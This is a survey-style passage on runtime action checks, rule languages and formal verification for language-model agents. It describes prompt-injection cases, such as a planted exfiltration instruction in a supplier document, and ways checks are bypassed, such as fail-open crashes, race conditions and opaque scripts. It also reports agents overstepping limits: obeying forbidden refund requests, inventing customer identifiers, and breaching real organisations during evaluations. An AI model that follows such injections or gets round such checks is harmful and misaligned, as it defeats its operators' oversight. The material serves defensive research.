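A checker can be sound and always finish if it is allowed to reject some safe programs. Programmers accept this from type checkers, which reject a program that multiplies a name by three even if that line can never run. Pérez-Acle's general condition for such a checker to be good enough is that there is a checkable set of programs that includes everything it has to allow and nothing that is forbidden. The set can leave out any other safe programs.

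One of his examples is the Linux kernel's verifier for extensions called eBPF programs, which admits only programs it can prove safe. Another is proof-carrying code, where a program's author supplies a proof with it for the receiving system to check.

The checker also rejects some safe programs that would do useful work. Pérez-Acle measured this loss for a crude test that rejects any program containing the forbidden operation, even in a part that never runs. He applied the test to every possible machine of a very simple type. It admitted 72 per cent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47 per cent of those with five. For the rule about secrets, the crude test rejected any machine that published output, and the share of compliant machines it admitted fell from 35 to 11 per cent. Machines this small can be classified exactly, so a better checker would have admitted all the safe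 ones. For programs in general, every sound checker rejects infinitely many safe ones, but a better checker may reject fewer of those that people want to run.

Schneider notes the same drawback for monitors, where a rule stricter than the intended one still prevents every violation but also forbids harmless runs. A designer can use a stricter rule when a monitor can't enforce the intended one. For instance, a monitor can't detect whether a message reveals the contents of a file, but it can block all messages after the program has read one. That also blocks a message that only reports that the work is finished.

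An agent can often rewrite a program that the checker has rejected, especially if it receives the reason, as in Thompson's design for code generation. A false rejection then requires another attempt but doesn't end the task. Retries are safe with a sound checker, which rejects every unsafe program, but each retry gives a fallible judge another chance to approve one.

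## Rule languages and action checks for language-model agents

Suppose a passenger asks an airline's customer-service agent to cancel a three-day-old booking, claiming to have made it two hours ago. The airline allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking. The language model can cancel a booking only by writing a tool call, a short piece of structured text such as `cancel_reservation(id = "K7Q2")`, which the harness around the model parses. Without a check, the harness passes the call to the booking system, which confirms that the booking exists and cancels it.

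An action check sits between the harness and the booking system. It receives the proposed call, looks up the booking in the airline's database and finds that it was made 72 hours ago. It then returns a refusal in place of the tool's result, such as "not cancelled: booking is more than 24 hours old". The harness adds the refusal to the prompt, and the model proposes something else, perhaps an explanation to the passenger. If the booking had been two hours old, the check would have passed the call on unchanged. The passenger's false claim does not affect the check, which does not read the conversation.

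Developers can write such checks in any ordinary programming language. Since 2025, researchers have also proposed special rule languages, which differ mainly in whether a rule can refer to a single call, the calls before it, the data that influenced it, or what is likely to happen next.

### Rules about a single action

In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. This is a complete rule:

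```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The harness evaluates the rule whenever the agent proposes a transfer. `is_to_family_member` is a predicate, a function that returns true or false, and the exclamation mark means "not". If the recipient isn't a verified family member, the agent pauses until the user approves or rejects the transfer. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action or prompt a language model to reconsider.

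The rule is easy to read because the difficult part is inside the predicate. Another example predicate, which checks whether a message contains sensitive information, would usually need a fallible judge. Asking a model to reconsider is also much weaker than stopping the agent, because the model may still go ahead.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun report that in their own tests AgentSpec prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe executions by code-writing agents and every hazardous action by simulated household robots. Its checks took milliseconds.

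### Rules about the order of actions

A shop may require its agent to confirm who a customer is before looking up an order. A check that examines only the proposed lookup can't apply this rule. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a customer gave an order number and asked to return a camera. The agent fetched and disclosed the order's details without identifying the customer, even though a second language model was supervising it.

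Their own system, Agent-C, records every earlier call with its inputs, its result and relevant facts from the database. The rule for this case requires an earlier call to `find_user_id_by_email` that succeeded and returned the owner of the order in question. Without the owner condition, a customer could identify themselves correctly and then read someone else's order.

Agent-C combines the rule, the list and the proposed call into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether the formula can be true. If it can't, the call doesn't run. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can discard the call as far back as the function name and let the model continue from there, a process related to token masking. Commercial providers don't reveal all the token probabilities, so with their models Agent-C has to request the whole call again. After a set number of failures, the model gets an error message.

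A rule can also require a later action, such as closing a file after opening it. Agent-C checks this when the model tries to finish. If the file is still open, Agent-C ends the session with an error, but it can't make the model close the file.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop and an airline under a written policy. With Agent-C, conformance was 100 per cent for every model, including in tests with hostile customers. Without Agent-C, it was 77.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7 per cent for GPT-5. In one case, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, although its prompt forbade this.

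The perfect score follows from the design, because a call that fails the solver's test never runs. The score covers only these two kinds of business and the rules the researchers had formalised for them. A more informative measure is the safe success rate, the share of tasks the agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule. This rate rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5. For the open model Qwen3-32B, it roughly doubled on the shop tasks, from 25.5 to 53.3 per cent.

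*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that an agent can load. A skill's documentation often sets conditions on its use, but usually nothing enforces them. In one recorded run, an agent processing dashcam video to find moving objects first had to estimate the camera's motion. The specification required it to validate this estimate before using it, but the agent skipped the validation. Checking calls one at a time would have missed this, because each call was individually valid and the final output passed its format check.

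VIGIL turns the general requirement into a rule about the estimate in that run, and a solver checks the record against the rule. If they conflict, the solver identifies the call responsible. On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL found 95.8 per cent of the violations, and 89.6 per cent of its alarms were correct. The solver is exact, so most errors probably arise earlier, when the software turns raw tool calls into events and written requirements into rules. In another 216 runs with published skills, the researchers confirmed 34 violations. One involved a defect in NVIDIA's skills, which the maintainer acknowledged.

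### Rules about where data came from

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize a supplier's document. The document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, reads a confidential file and proposes an email. The danger comes from the combination of these three ordinary actions.

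Their system, FORGE, records which events could have influenced which others. It can then block the email with one rule:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The rule is in Datalog, a language developed for querying databases. It denies action *a* if *a* sends something outside the organisation and may depend on both untrusted text and sensitive data. Further rules pass the labels along, so anything that depends on a tainted event is tainted too. If one agent reads the supplier's document and asks a second agent to send the email, the request keeps the label. Datalog also guarantees that evaluating these rules on a finite set of facts finishes with a single answer.

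The drawback is that a cautious monitor has to treat everything an agent has read as something that may have influenced its next action, because nobody can tell which words in a prompt caused a model's choice. After reading the supplier's document and the confidential file, the agent in the example could no longer send any email outside the organisation, even a harmless one. Palumbo and colleagues still report that their approach is about as secure as an existing information-flow defence and completes substantially more tasks on AgentDojo, the benchmark for planted instructions that Ray also used.

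CaMeL, a design from 2025, fixes the agent's plan before any untrusted text arrives. One of its two language models sees only the user's request and writes this plan as a short program. The other extracts values from untrusted documents but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may receive it.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the plumber's invoice. The program might be:

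```
invoice = read_file("plumber.pdf")
amount = extract(invoice, "total due")
pay("plumber", amount)
```

An instruction hidden in the invoice can't add a step or change the payee, because the program was complete before either model read the invoice. This separates instructions from data, which an ordinary prompt doesn't do. The invoice can still supply a false amount, but the label on `amount` shows that the value came from the invoice, so a rule can require the user's approval before the payment.

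The approach is poorly suited to requests such as "do whatever my manager's email asks", where the steps depend on text that the planning model must not see. FORGE lets the agent choose its steps as it goes, so the agent can attempt such a request, but it may do most of the work before a rule blocks the final step.

### Acting on a predicted violation

Some checks trigger too late to prevent a violation. If a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, a check that triggers after ten minutes can only report the violation.

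*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) tries to intervene earlier. It describes each state by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a robot is in the kitchen, and counts how often each state follows another in recorded runs. In one example, when the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off, the next state had the stove on in 31 of 184 cases, or 17 per cent. These frequencies form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. The monitor uses this model to calculate the probability that the robot will stay safe, and intervenes if the probability is below a threshold.

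The table gives results for simulated household tasks, with an agent based on the 2024 model GPT-4o mini:

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent and let it plan again | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

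The strictest setting had very few unsafe runs, but the agent completed only about one task in ten. That setting had 25 unsafe runs for every 100 completed tasks, compared with 29 when the monitor only issued warnings and 68 with no monitor. By this measure, warnings were nearly as effective as the strictest setting, and the agent completed more than four times as many tasks with them. An operator who can't accept any fire would still prefer the strictest setting, or not use the agent at all.

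ProbGuard's developers also tested the monitor in a driving simulator. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned of every violation, but the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. At 0.7, the longest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

The probabilities are rough, because each Markov chain came from only 30 recorded runs. The researchers calculate that a formal guarantee for the household tasks would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Even then, the guarantee would hold only if the chosen facts captured everything relevant about the past.

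### Checking the plan before the first action

A warning lets the agent change course but doesn't show it a safe way to finish its task. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the model write a plan as a graph of steps and conditions. A program verifier checks the plan before any tool runs.

In the paper's airline example, the agent may cancel a booking only if it is less than 24 hours old and the passenger hasn't flown any of the flights. If a plan checks only the booking's age before cancelling, the verifier finds the missing check and the model has to repair the plan. The verifier also confirms that each call meets the tool's precondition and that the plan can't get stuck between steps. Common procedures, such as refunds, come as sub-plans that the verifier has already checked.

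The agent may still depart from its plan, and sometimes the model fails to produce a plan that passes within eight retries, so a runtime monitor also checks every call. After a call is blocked, the agent receives the remaining steps of the plan. Plans also help with rules about later actions, such as reading a file back after writing it. The verifier can confirm that every route to successful completion includes the read, whereas a check on the write cannot determine whether the agent will read the file later.

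He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks and reported no violations with Soteria. The table shows the safe success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four, and the average cost per task.

| Tasks | No checks | AgentSpec | Soteria | Cost without checks | Cost with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service (50) | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Shop service (114) | 46.5% | 37.7% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
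| Long office and computer tasks (43) | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

Soteria costs more in customer service because the model writes a new plan at each turn. The long tasks need only one plan, so the agent wastes fewer steps.

The planning may matter less than the paper's emphasis suggests. When the researchers added the parts one at a time on the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini had a safe success rate of 44 per cent with an unverified plan. Verification raised this to 46, sub-plans to 50 and the runtime monitor to 60. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 32, 32, 38 and 62 per cent. The monitor accounts for most of the gain for both models, though it might have helped less without a plan to fall back on.

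The comparison with AgentSpec also needs some caution. Across the four models, AgentSpec's conformance ranged from 46.5 to 93.0 per cent, mostly well below what its developers reported on other tasks. He and colleagues set up the rival systems themselves and may not have achieved the best performance from them. They also corrected and added to their formal rules while auditing the results, so a test on new tasks with the rules fixed in advance would be more convincing.

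### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results with a language model as the verifier. It covers 2,970 conversations on τ-bench with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In some set-ups, the model that chose the actions also reviewed them, using a separate prompt, and could reject a proposal up to three times per turn. For GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, the verifier intercepted 94 per cent of non-compliant proposals. Yet in most settings, fewer than 5 per cent of tasks ended both safely and correctly.

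The table compares the agents without a verifier and with one that had the written policy in its prompt.

| Model and tasks | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, with verifier | Safe success, with verifier | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
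| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

The safe success rate was no better without the verifier, so the verifier didn't cause the low rate. The overall success rate hardly changed either. The "tax" was mainly the extra computing, which brought the operator almost no benefit. A rejection on its own did little harm. Conversations where the verifier rejected something but no tool returned an error succeeded 18.7 per cent of the time, compared with 21.3 per cent for those with neither problem.

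Most of the violations on the shop tasks involved invented identifiers. In one conversation without a verifier, the customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent completed the task. An audit found invented identifiers in 93.7 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's shop conversations, which is hard to reconcile with a verifier that intercepts 94 per cent of violations. The two figures probably measure different things. Sah and colleagues propose replacing the verifier's judgement of identifiers with code that rejects any identifier the agent hasn't received from an earlier tool call.

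In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) treat the verifier tax as the field's most consequential empirical finding, but note that it rests on one study and needs independent replication. They attribute the low safe success rate to blocked agents finding other unsafe routes. That can't be the main reason, because the rate was just as low for agents that weren't blocked.

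### When checks raise the success rate

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that checks can help an agent complete its tasks. They wrote four short checks in ordinary code for the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench. With GPT-4o mini, the success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent over 250 runs. A repeat with 750 new runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but the researchers haven't replicated that result and consider it only suggestive.

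The checks helped because the simulated airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, so a run usually can't recover after the agent wrongly cancels a booking. No error message alerts the agent to the mistake, and 78 per cent of the failures without checks were silent in this way. Blocking the call keeps the database intact and shows the agent that something is wrong.

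One task resembles the case of the passenger's false claim at the start of this section. The agent handled it correctly in all 16 runs with checks, but in at most one of 16 without them.

The individual checks varied a lot in quality. The cancellation check blocked 161 actions, all correctly, and accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The baggage check blocked 42 actions, 40 of them wrongly. It was as deterministic as the others, so it would have made the same mistakes every time.

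Correctly blocking an action doesn't ensure that the agent recovers. On one task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. The checks were also redundant on the shop tasks, where the tools themselves refuse forbidden requests. The success rate there fell from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent, which could be due to chance.

The two studies differ partly because they measured different things. Reddy and colleagues scored only the final database, so a run could count as a success even if the agent invented an identifier. Sah and colleagues also audited the steps, so their safe success rates are not comparable with Reddy and colleagues' success rates.

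That doesn't explain why the verifier also failed to improve ordinary success. A more likely reason is that the written checks read the database, while the verifier was the same small model given much the same text as before. Ray makes a similar point in an analysis of fallible judges, that a second judge helps only if it supplies new information. The models and tasks also differed, and neither study isolated the effect of the type of check.

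Agent-C and Soteria provide some support for this explanation. Both use exact checks and both raised the safe success rate on similar tasks, so blocking actions doesn't inevitably lead to a low rate. But part of the benefit may come from the message that accompanies a block. Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well, and they evaluated their checks on the same tasks they had written them for.

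### When an action bypasses the check

An action check can guarantee its rule only if every action that has an effect passes through it, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. Palumbo and colleagues explicitly assume this in their design, and also assume that the facts the rules use are accurate. Li and colleagues point out that VIGIL can't monitor what happens inside an opaque script. For example, if an agent is allowed to run its own programs, a rule about the email tool doesn't cover a program that contacts a mail server directly.

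A check can also miss a violation because of timing. Suppose two agents share a budget with 100 left, and each proposes a payment of 60 at the same moment. If both checks read the balance before either payment goes through, both payments will pass, and the agents will spend 120. To prevent this, the check and the payment have to form a single operation that no other payment can interrupt.

Another gap can come from what the software does when a check crashes or keeps rejecting the agent's proposals. In Reddy and colleagues' code, the call goes ahead if a check crashes. Sah and colleagues' system accepted the agent's last proposal after three rejections in a row, which happened in 28 conversations. These choices are reasonable in an experiment because they keep the runs going, but in a deployed system, anyone who could make the check crash could get past it.

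The boundary around the whole system can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. Rules that apply inside a test environment offer little protection if the agent's actions can reach systems outside it.

Designers can make a check harder to bypass by limiting the agent's credentials. If only the component that runs the check has the password for the payment system, a script that the agent writes can't pay anyone directly. Designers can also put a rule inside the tool, as in the simulated shop, where the cancellation tool rejects a forbidden request however it arrives. Putting the rule in the tool works well when the rule concerns one order or one account. A rule like FORGE's, which depends on what several agents have read, still needs a monitor that tracks all of them.

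## Where the specification comes from and what it leaves out

A check that no action can bypass still enforces only the rule someone wrote, and a proof is only as good as its specification and its model of the world. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a UK research programme, Nora Ammann (2026) expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people will have to audit these carefully.

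### Formalising a refund rule

Suppose a shop tells its customer-service agent to "refund only eligible customers", and its terms allow returns within 30 days. A programmer has to turn this into a condition that software can check against the shop's database.

"Customer" could mean the account holder, the person who paid or the person who received the item as a gift. Eligibility could apply to a customer or to an order. If the programmer applies it to the customer, anyone with a recent purchase could get a refund on a five-year-old one. The 30 days could run from the order, the dispatch or the delivery, and if the delivery date is missing, the check still has to allow or refuse the refund. "Refund" might or might not include vouchers and store credit. Because "only" limits which refunds are allowed without requiring any, an agent that refuses every refund complies with the rule.

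The programmer might settle on this rule:

```
allow refund(order, amount) if
    order.customer == session.customer
    and today - order.delivered <= 30 days
    and amount <= order.total
```

The rule has valid syntax, refers only to fields that exist, contains no contradiction, and allows some refunds while blocking others. A verifier could prove that no refund reaches the payment system unless all three of the rule's conditions hold. But a customer who bought a coat for £60 can ask for the refund three times and receive £180, because each payment is within the limit.

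The programmer can fix this by comparing the order's total refunds with its price. But if the agent also has a tool for correcting delivery dates, a customer can make an old order eligible by persuading the agent to change its date. The database fields are only a proxy for eligibility, just as a box around a photograph is only a proxy for the images a network will receive. Each gap is easy to close once someone notices it, but noticing it requires knowing what the shop wants, which isn't in the rule.

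### How well language models translate into formal languages

Writing formal rules takes expertise, so researchers have tried having language models do it. The most cited measurement is in *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested translation into PDDL, a language that describes a planning problem by its starting facts, its goal and the available actions. A conventional planner can work out the steps from that description. The models received the actions and an English description of a task, and had to write the starting facts and the goal. The tasks came from three simple settings: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

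Two PDDL files can describe the same problem in different ways, so comparing their text could reject a correct file. Zuo and colleagues wrote a program that turns each file into a graph, adds any facts that must be true whenever the goal is reached, and checks whether the graphs match. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1 per cent had valid syntax and 94.4 per cent described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8 per cent described the right problem according to the graph comparison.

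With about 70 per cent of the files, the planner would therefore have produced a working plan for the wrong task. In one benchmark task, for example, three blocks stand in two towers and the goal is to turn each tower upside down. If a translation gave the starting arrangement as the goal, the planner would correctly return an empty plan.

The best result was 34.2 per cent, from the open model Gemma 2 27B after further training on such translations. Dantas and colleagues report the two figures as a range, 24.8 to 34.2 per cent, and call specification the bottleneck for safe agents. Each end of that range is one model's score on the same benchmark, not a margin of error. Many of the mistakes had little to do with meaning. The models kept adding object types to files for settings that don't use them, probably because published examples often include them, and scores rose considerably when Zuo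 and colleagues ignored these additions. The models date from 2024, and the texts were planning tasks, not safety rules. The study is good evidence that valid syntax is a poor sign of correct meaning, but it can't show how often a current model would mistranslate a refund rule.

Dantas and colleagues rated their evidence for this figure "Very Low", the lowest rating in GRADE, a grading scheme from medical research. The rating means that the true value is likely to differ substantially from the figure. Seven of their nine principal claims got that rating and the other two got "Moderate". Their grading was also lenient, because they started every claim at "High", whereas observational studies start at "Low" under GRADE's guidelines.

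Their collection of studies also has gaps. One reviewer chose the 38 studies. When three of the researchers repeated the search in September 2026, they agreed well on what to include, but the new search returned only 13 of the 38. It also found 11 studies that all three would have included but the review had left out, ten of which were available at the time of the original search.

Some translation tools reduce errors by asking the user about ambiguous requirements, and others break a long requirement into simpler parts. Dantas and colleagues found no study with an error rate in meaning below 10 per cent for open-ended tasks. Asking questions would help with the refund rule, because some of the answers aren't in the text. If the shop has never decided when the 30 days begin, even a perfect translator can't work it out from the rule.

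### From agent instructions to Cedar rules

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a system that automatically writes an agent's safety rules in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules from Amazon Web Services. A program first uses the agent's tool definitions to derive a schema, which lists the actions and data that a rule may mention. Gemini 3 Pro then drafts rules from the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions and any policy documents. Cedar's software checks the draft and returns any errors, with up to three retries allowed. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks whether the rules match the original text.

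Mondl and colleagues call the results "formally verified". The formal checks cover syntax, agreement with the schema, contradictions between rules, and vacuous rules, which have no effect. The flawed refund rule would pass all of them. Only the language model checks whether the rules match the meaning of the English text, and it can make mistakes.

Mondl and colleagues tested the system on MedAgentBench, in which agents work with electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had earlier written 88 rules with help from GPT-5.2 and coded checks for 23 of them by hand. Mondl's team translated that policy into new rules and replayed recorded runs through them.

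| Tasks | Agent's tools | Unsafe under the 23 hand-coded rules | Blocked by the Cedar rules | Blocked, of runs that tried to change a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Plain web requests | 39.0% | 30.3% | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary | Dedicated tools | 23.0% | 57.7% | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary | Dedicated tools with hand-coded checks | 0.0% | 55.7% | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial | Plain web requests | 78.0% | 72.0% | 34 of 34 |
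| Adversarial | Dedicated tools | 62.0% | 82.0% | 33 of 33 |
| Adversarial | Dedicated tools with hand-coded checks | 0.0% | 85.7% | 32 of 32 |

Mondl and colleagues conclude that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded ones, because their rules block many runs that comply with those 23. That is plausible, but they don't say how many policy rules their translation covers. Their appendix lists 29 Cedar rules that blocked at least one action. Fifteen came from the policy text, and Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed the other 14 from the code of Hong and colleagues' server because the policy text didn't contain the details. There may be other rules that never blocked anything in these runs.

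They also write that their block rate is consistently higher than the earlier team's rate of unsafe runs, but it is lower for plain web requests. So some plain-request runs that broke the hand-coded rules must have got past the Cedar rules. None of them tried to change a record, because the Cedar rules blocked every plain-request run that did.

The last column of the table is the most worrying, because it shows that the Cedar rules blocked nearly every run that tried to change a record, even on ordinary tasks. A single rule forbidding all changes would have scored slightly better. The two most active rules require the agent to restate which patient it is dealing with and to get confirmation before any change. Both sound sensible for a hospital, but the runs were recordings, so the agent could not respond to a block by asking for confirmation. Mondl and colleagues measured only what the rules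 block, not whether an agent could still do its job under them, though they warn that overly strict rules lead developers to switch protection off.

Cedar's enforcement is still exact, whatever the prompt contains, and if the check itself fails, the system blocks the action. Cedar rules are also fairly easy to read, which helps a reviewer find the gaps, and that review matters more than the label "formally verified".

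### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a much more ambitious use of specifications in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components. A *world model* describes how the system and its surroundings could behave. A *safety specification* defines which behaviour is acceptable. A *verifier* then produces either a proof, a probability bound or a comparable assurance that the system satisfies the specification in the world model.

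For the thermostat in the medicine store, the world model could give ranges for the outdoor temperature, the heat that passes through the walls and the error of the sensor. The specification could require the chance of exceeding 22°C in any year to be below one in a thousand. The world model should include every effect that matters to the specification, though it can leave out the rest, and it should err on the side of caution where feasible. For example, the engineer might allow for summers hotter than any on record. If the model leaves out the door, though, the guarantee doesn't cover a driver who props the door open in July.

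Writing such models by hand is slow, so a designer may prefer to learn one from data. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a learned world model is safe. A model of road conditions could be right on 99 days out of 100 and wrong on the one day with ice, when the prediction matters most. Errors can also persist, because the system's own decisions affect the data it learns from next. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning models that a verifier can analyse and whose error engineers can measure. Engineers could then add that error to the safety margin. The proposal is mostly a research plan, though it builds on early results.

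### Can a proof cover the physical world?

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so the most anyone can prove is a statement about an approximation of the world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. The proof didn't cover the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson writes that about half of Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 to about 40 per cent.

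He adds that the data for better models often doesn't exist. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

Steve Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark wrote one of the proposals that Dickson criticises. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replies that known physics covers everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering already has tested models and design rules. Another participant objects that nobody could predict from fundamental physics alone how water freezes under pressure, and that engineers instead rely on measurements and generous margins.

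This dispute matters less than the participants suggest, because a useful proof doesn't have to start from particle physics. A cautious lower limit on braking is enough to prove that the car will stop before a wall. Engineers have no comparable limit for a new virus in a human body, because nobody knows which quantities to bound.

Omohundro argues more convincingly that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable, as programmers do when they write code for a type checker. He wants to start with infrastructure, such as software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak cryptographic keys. An untrusted AI could then submit its designs with proofs, as in proof-carrying code. Another participant points out that a hostile AI could act outside the protected infrastructure. Omohundro agrees that this is a serious problem and expects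 the transition to be dangerous.

### Harms that nobody can define precisely

Dickson argues that no one can write a specification for many of the harms that worry people most. A genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context, so a rule against misinformation can't depend on the image alone. The developer of a chatbot doesn't know whether a reply will end up in a private email or a political speech, or whose beliefs it might affect.

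His other main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Proving that a new sequence is harmless would require a model of everything it could do in a human body. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he compares the demand to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

One reader calls Dickson's objection a straw man, because the proposals include narrower guarantees, such as a DNA machine that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. A program can check each order against a list of sequences, and someone could prove that the machine makes nothing on the list. But Dickson also quotes a broader aim from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which is to keep the risk of harmful applications below a set bound. A list can't guarantee that, because it omits pathogens that nobody has designed yet. His objection therefore holds only against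 the broad guarantee, and the narrow one would still be worth having.

Another participant in the discussion raised a harder case that involves only software. A programmer can prove that a program does what its author intended, but it is far harder to prove that the program will never send a harmless-looking request that triggers an unknown flaw in someone else's database. The specification would have to describe every way in which ordinary requests could damage other systems. Omohundro's approach would be to verify the database too, but this protects only the systems that someone has rebuilt.

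Young claims in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and not just practical. In ongoing work, Young proves that even simplified versions of the problem of having a system verify the meaning of its own output are NP-complete. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out verifying systems designed to be verified.

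The two sides agree more about proofs than about specifications. Dickson accepts that AI will probably help people find proofs, but sees little evidence that it will soon help them build models and define harm. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. The most visible attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice has since moved towards the narrower goal of using AI to write verified software.

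### What Safeguarded AI has demonstrated

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding body, launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical systems under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

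The programme has since dropped much of that plan. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million went to software tools for writing and checking formal models. ARIA later dropped the second phase of its trials in physical systems. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where a specification can often refer to code instead of human bodies or beliefs.

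According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, by December 2026 the agency was funding eight new projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The toolkit was still being built, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

The only results ARIA describes in any detail come from a team working on medicine supply chains. They interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its processes and identified promising uses for AI. They are now developing products with companies. This is groundwork, and ARIA doesn't report any AI system in use that has a quantitative safety guarantee of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues proposed.

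The best evidence for the new direction comes from an older programme at the US defence agency DARPA. Ammann notes that the programme's verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers while running on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter. The proofs used to verify it took a great deal of human effort, which AI might now reduce.

Even if proofs become easier to produce, people still have to decide what to prove. A shop can decide its refund rule alone, but people disagree about how much risk of a blackout is acceptable in exchange for cheaper electricity. ARIA has also funded six teams to study how specifications can reflect the values of the people they affect. For security, ARIA has a more practical way to look for missing requirements. Its 2026 call for proposals had one track for teams that build verified components and another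 for teams that attack them. An attack that succeeds despite a correct proof reveals something that the specification or its assumptions left out.

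## Keeping behaviour steady when the model or its environment changes

Even a good specification and a correct proof describe a system only as it was when someone checked it. Suppose a shop tests its refund agent on 500 recorded requests, then over the next year retrains the model, rewrites the prompt, adds a tool for issuing store credit and moves to newer processors. The test results don't show how the agent will behave after any of these changes.

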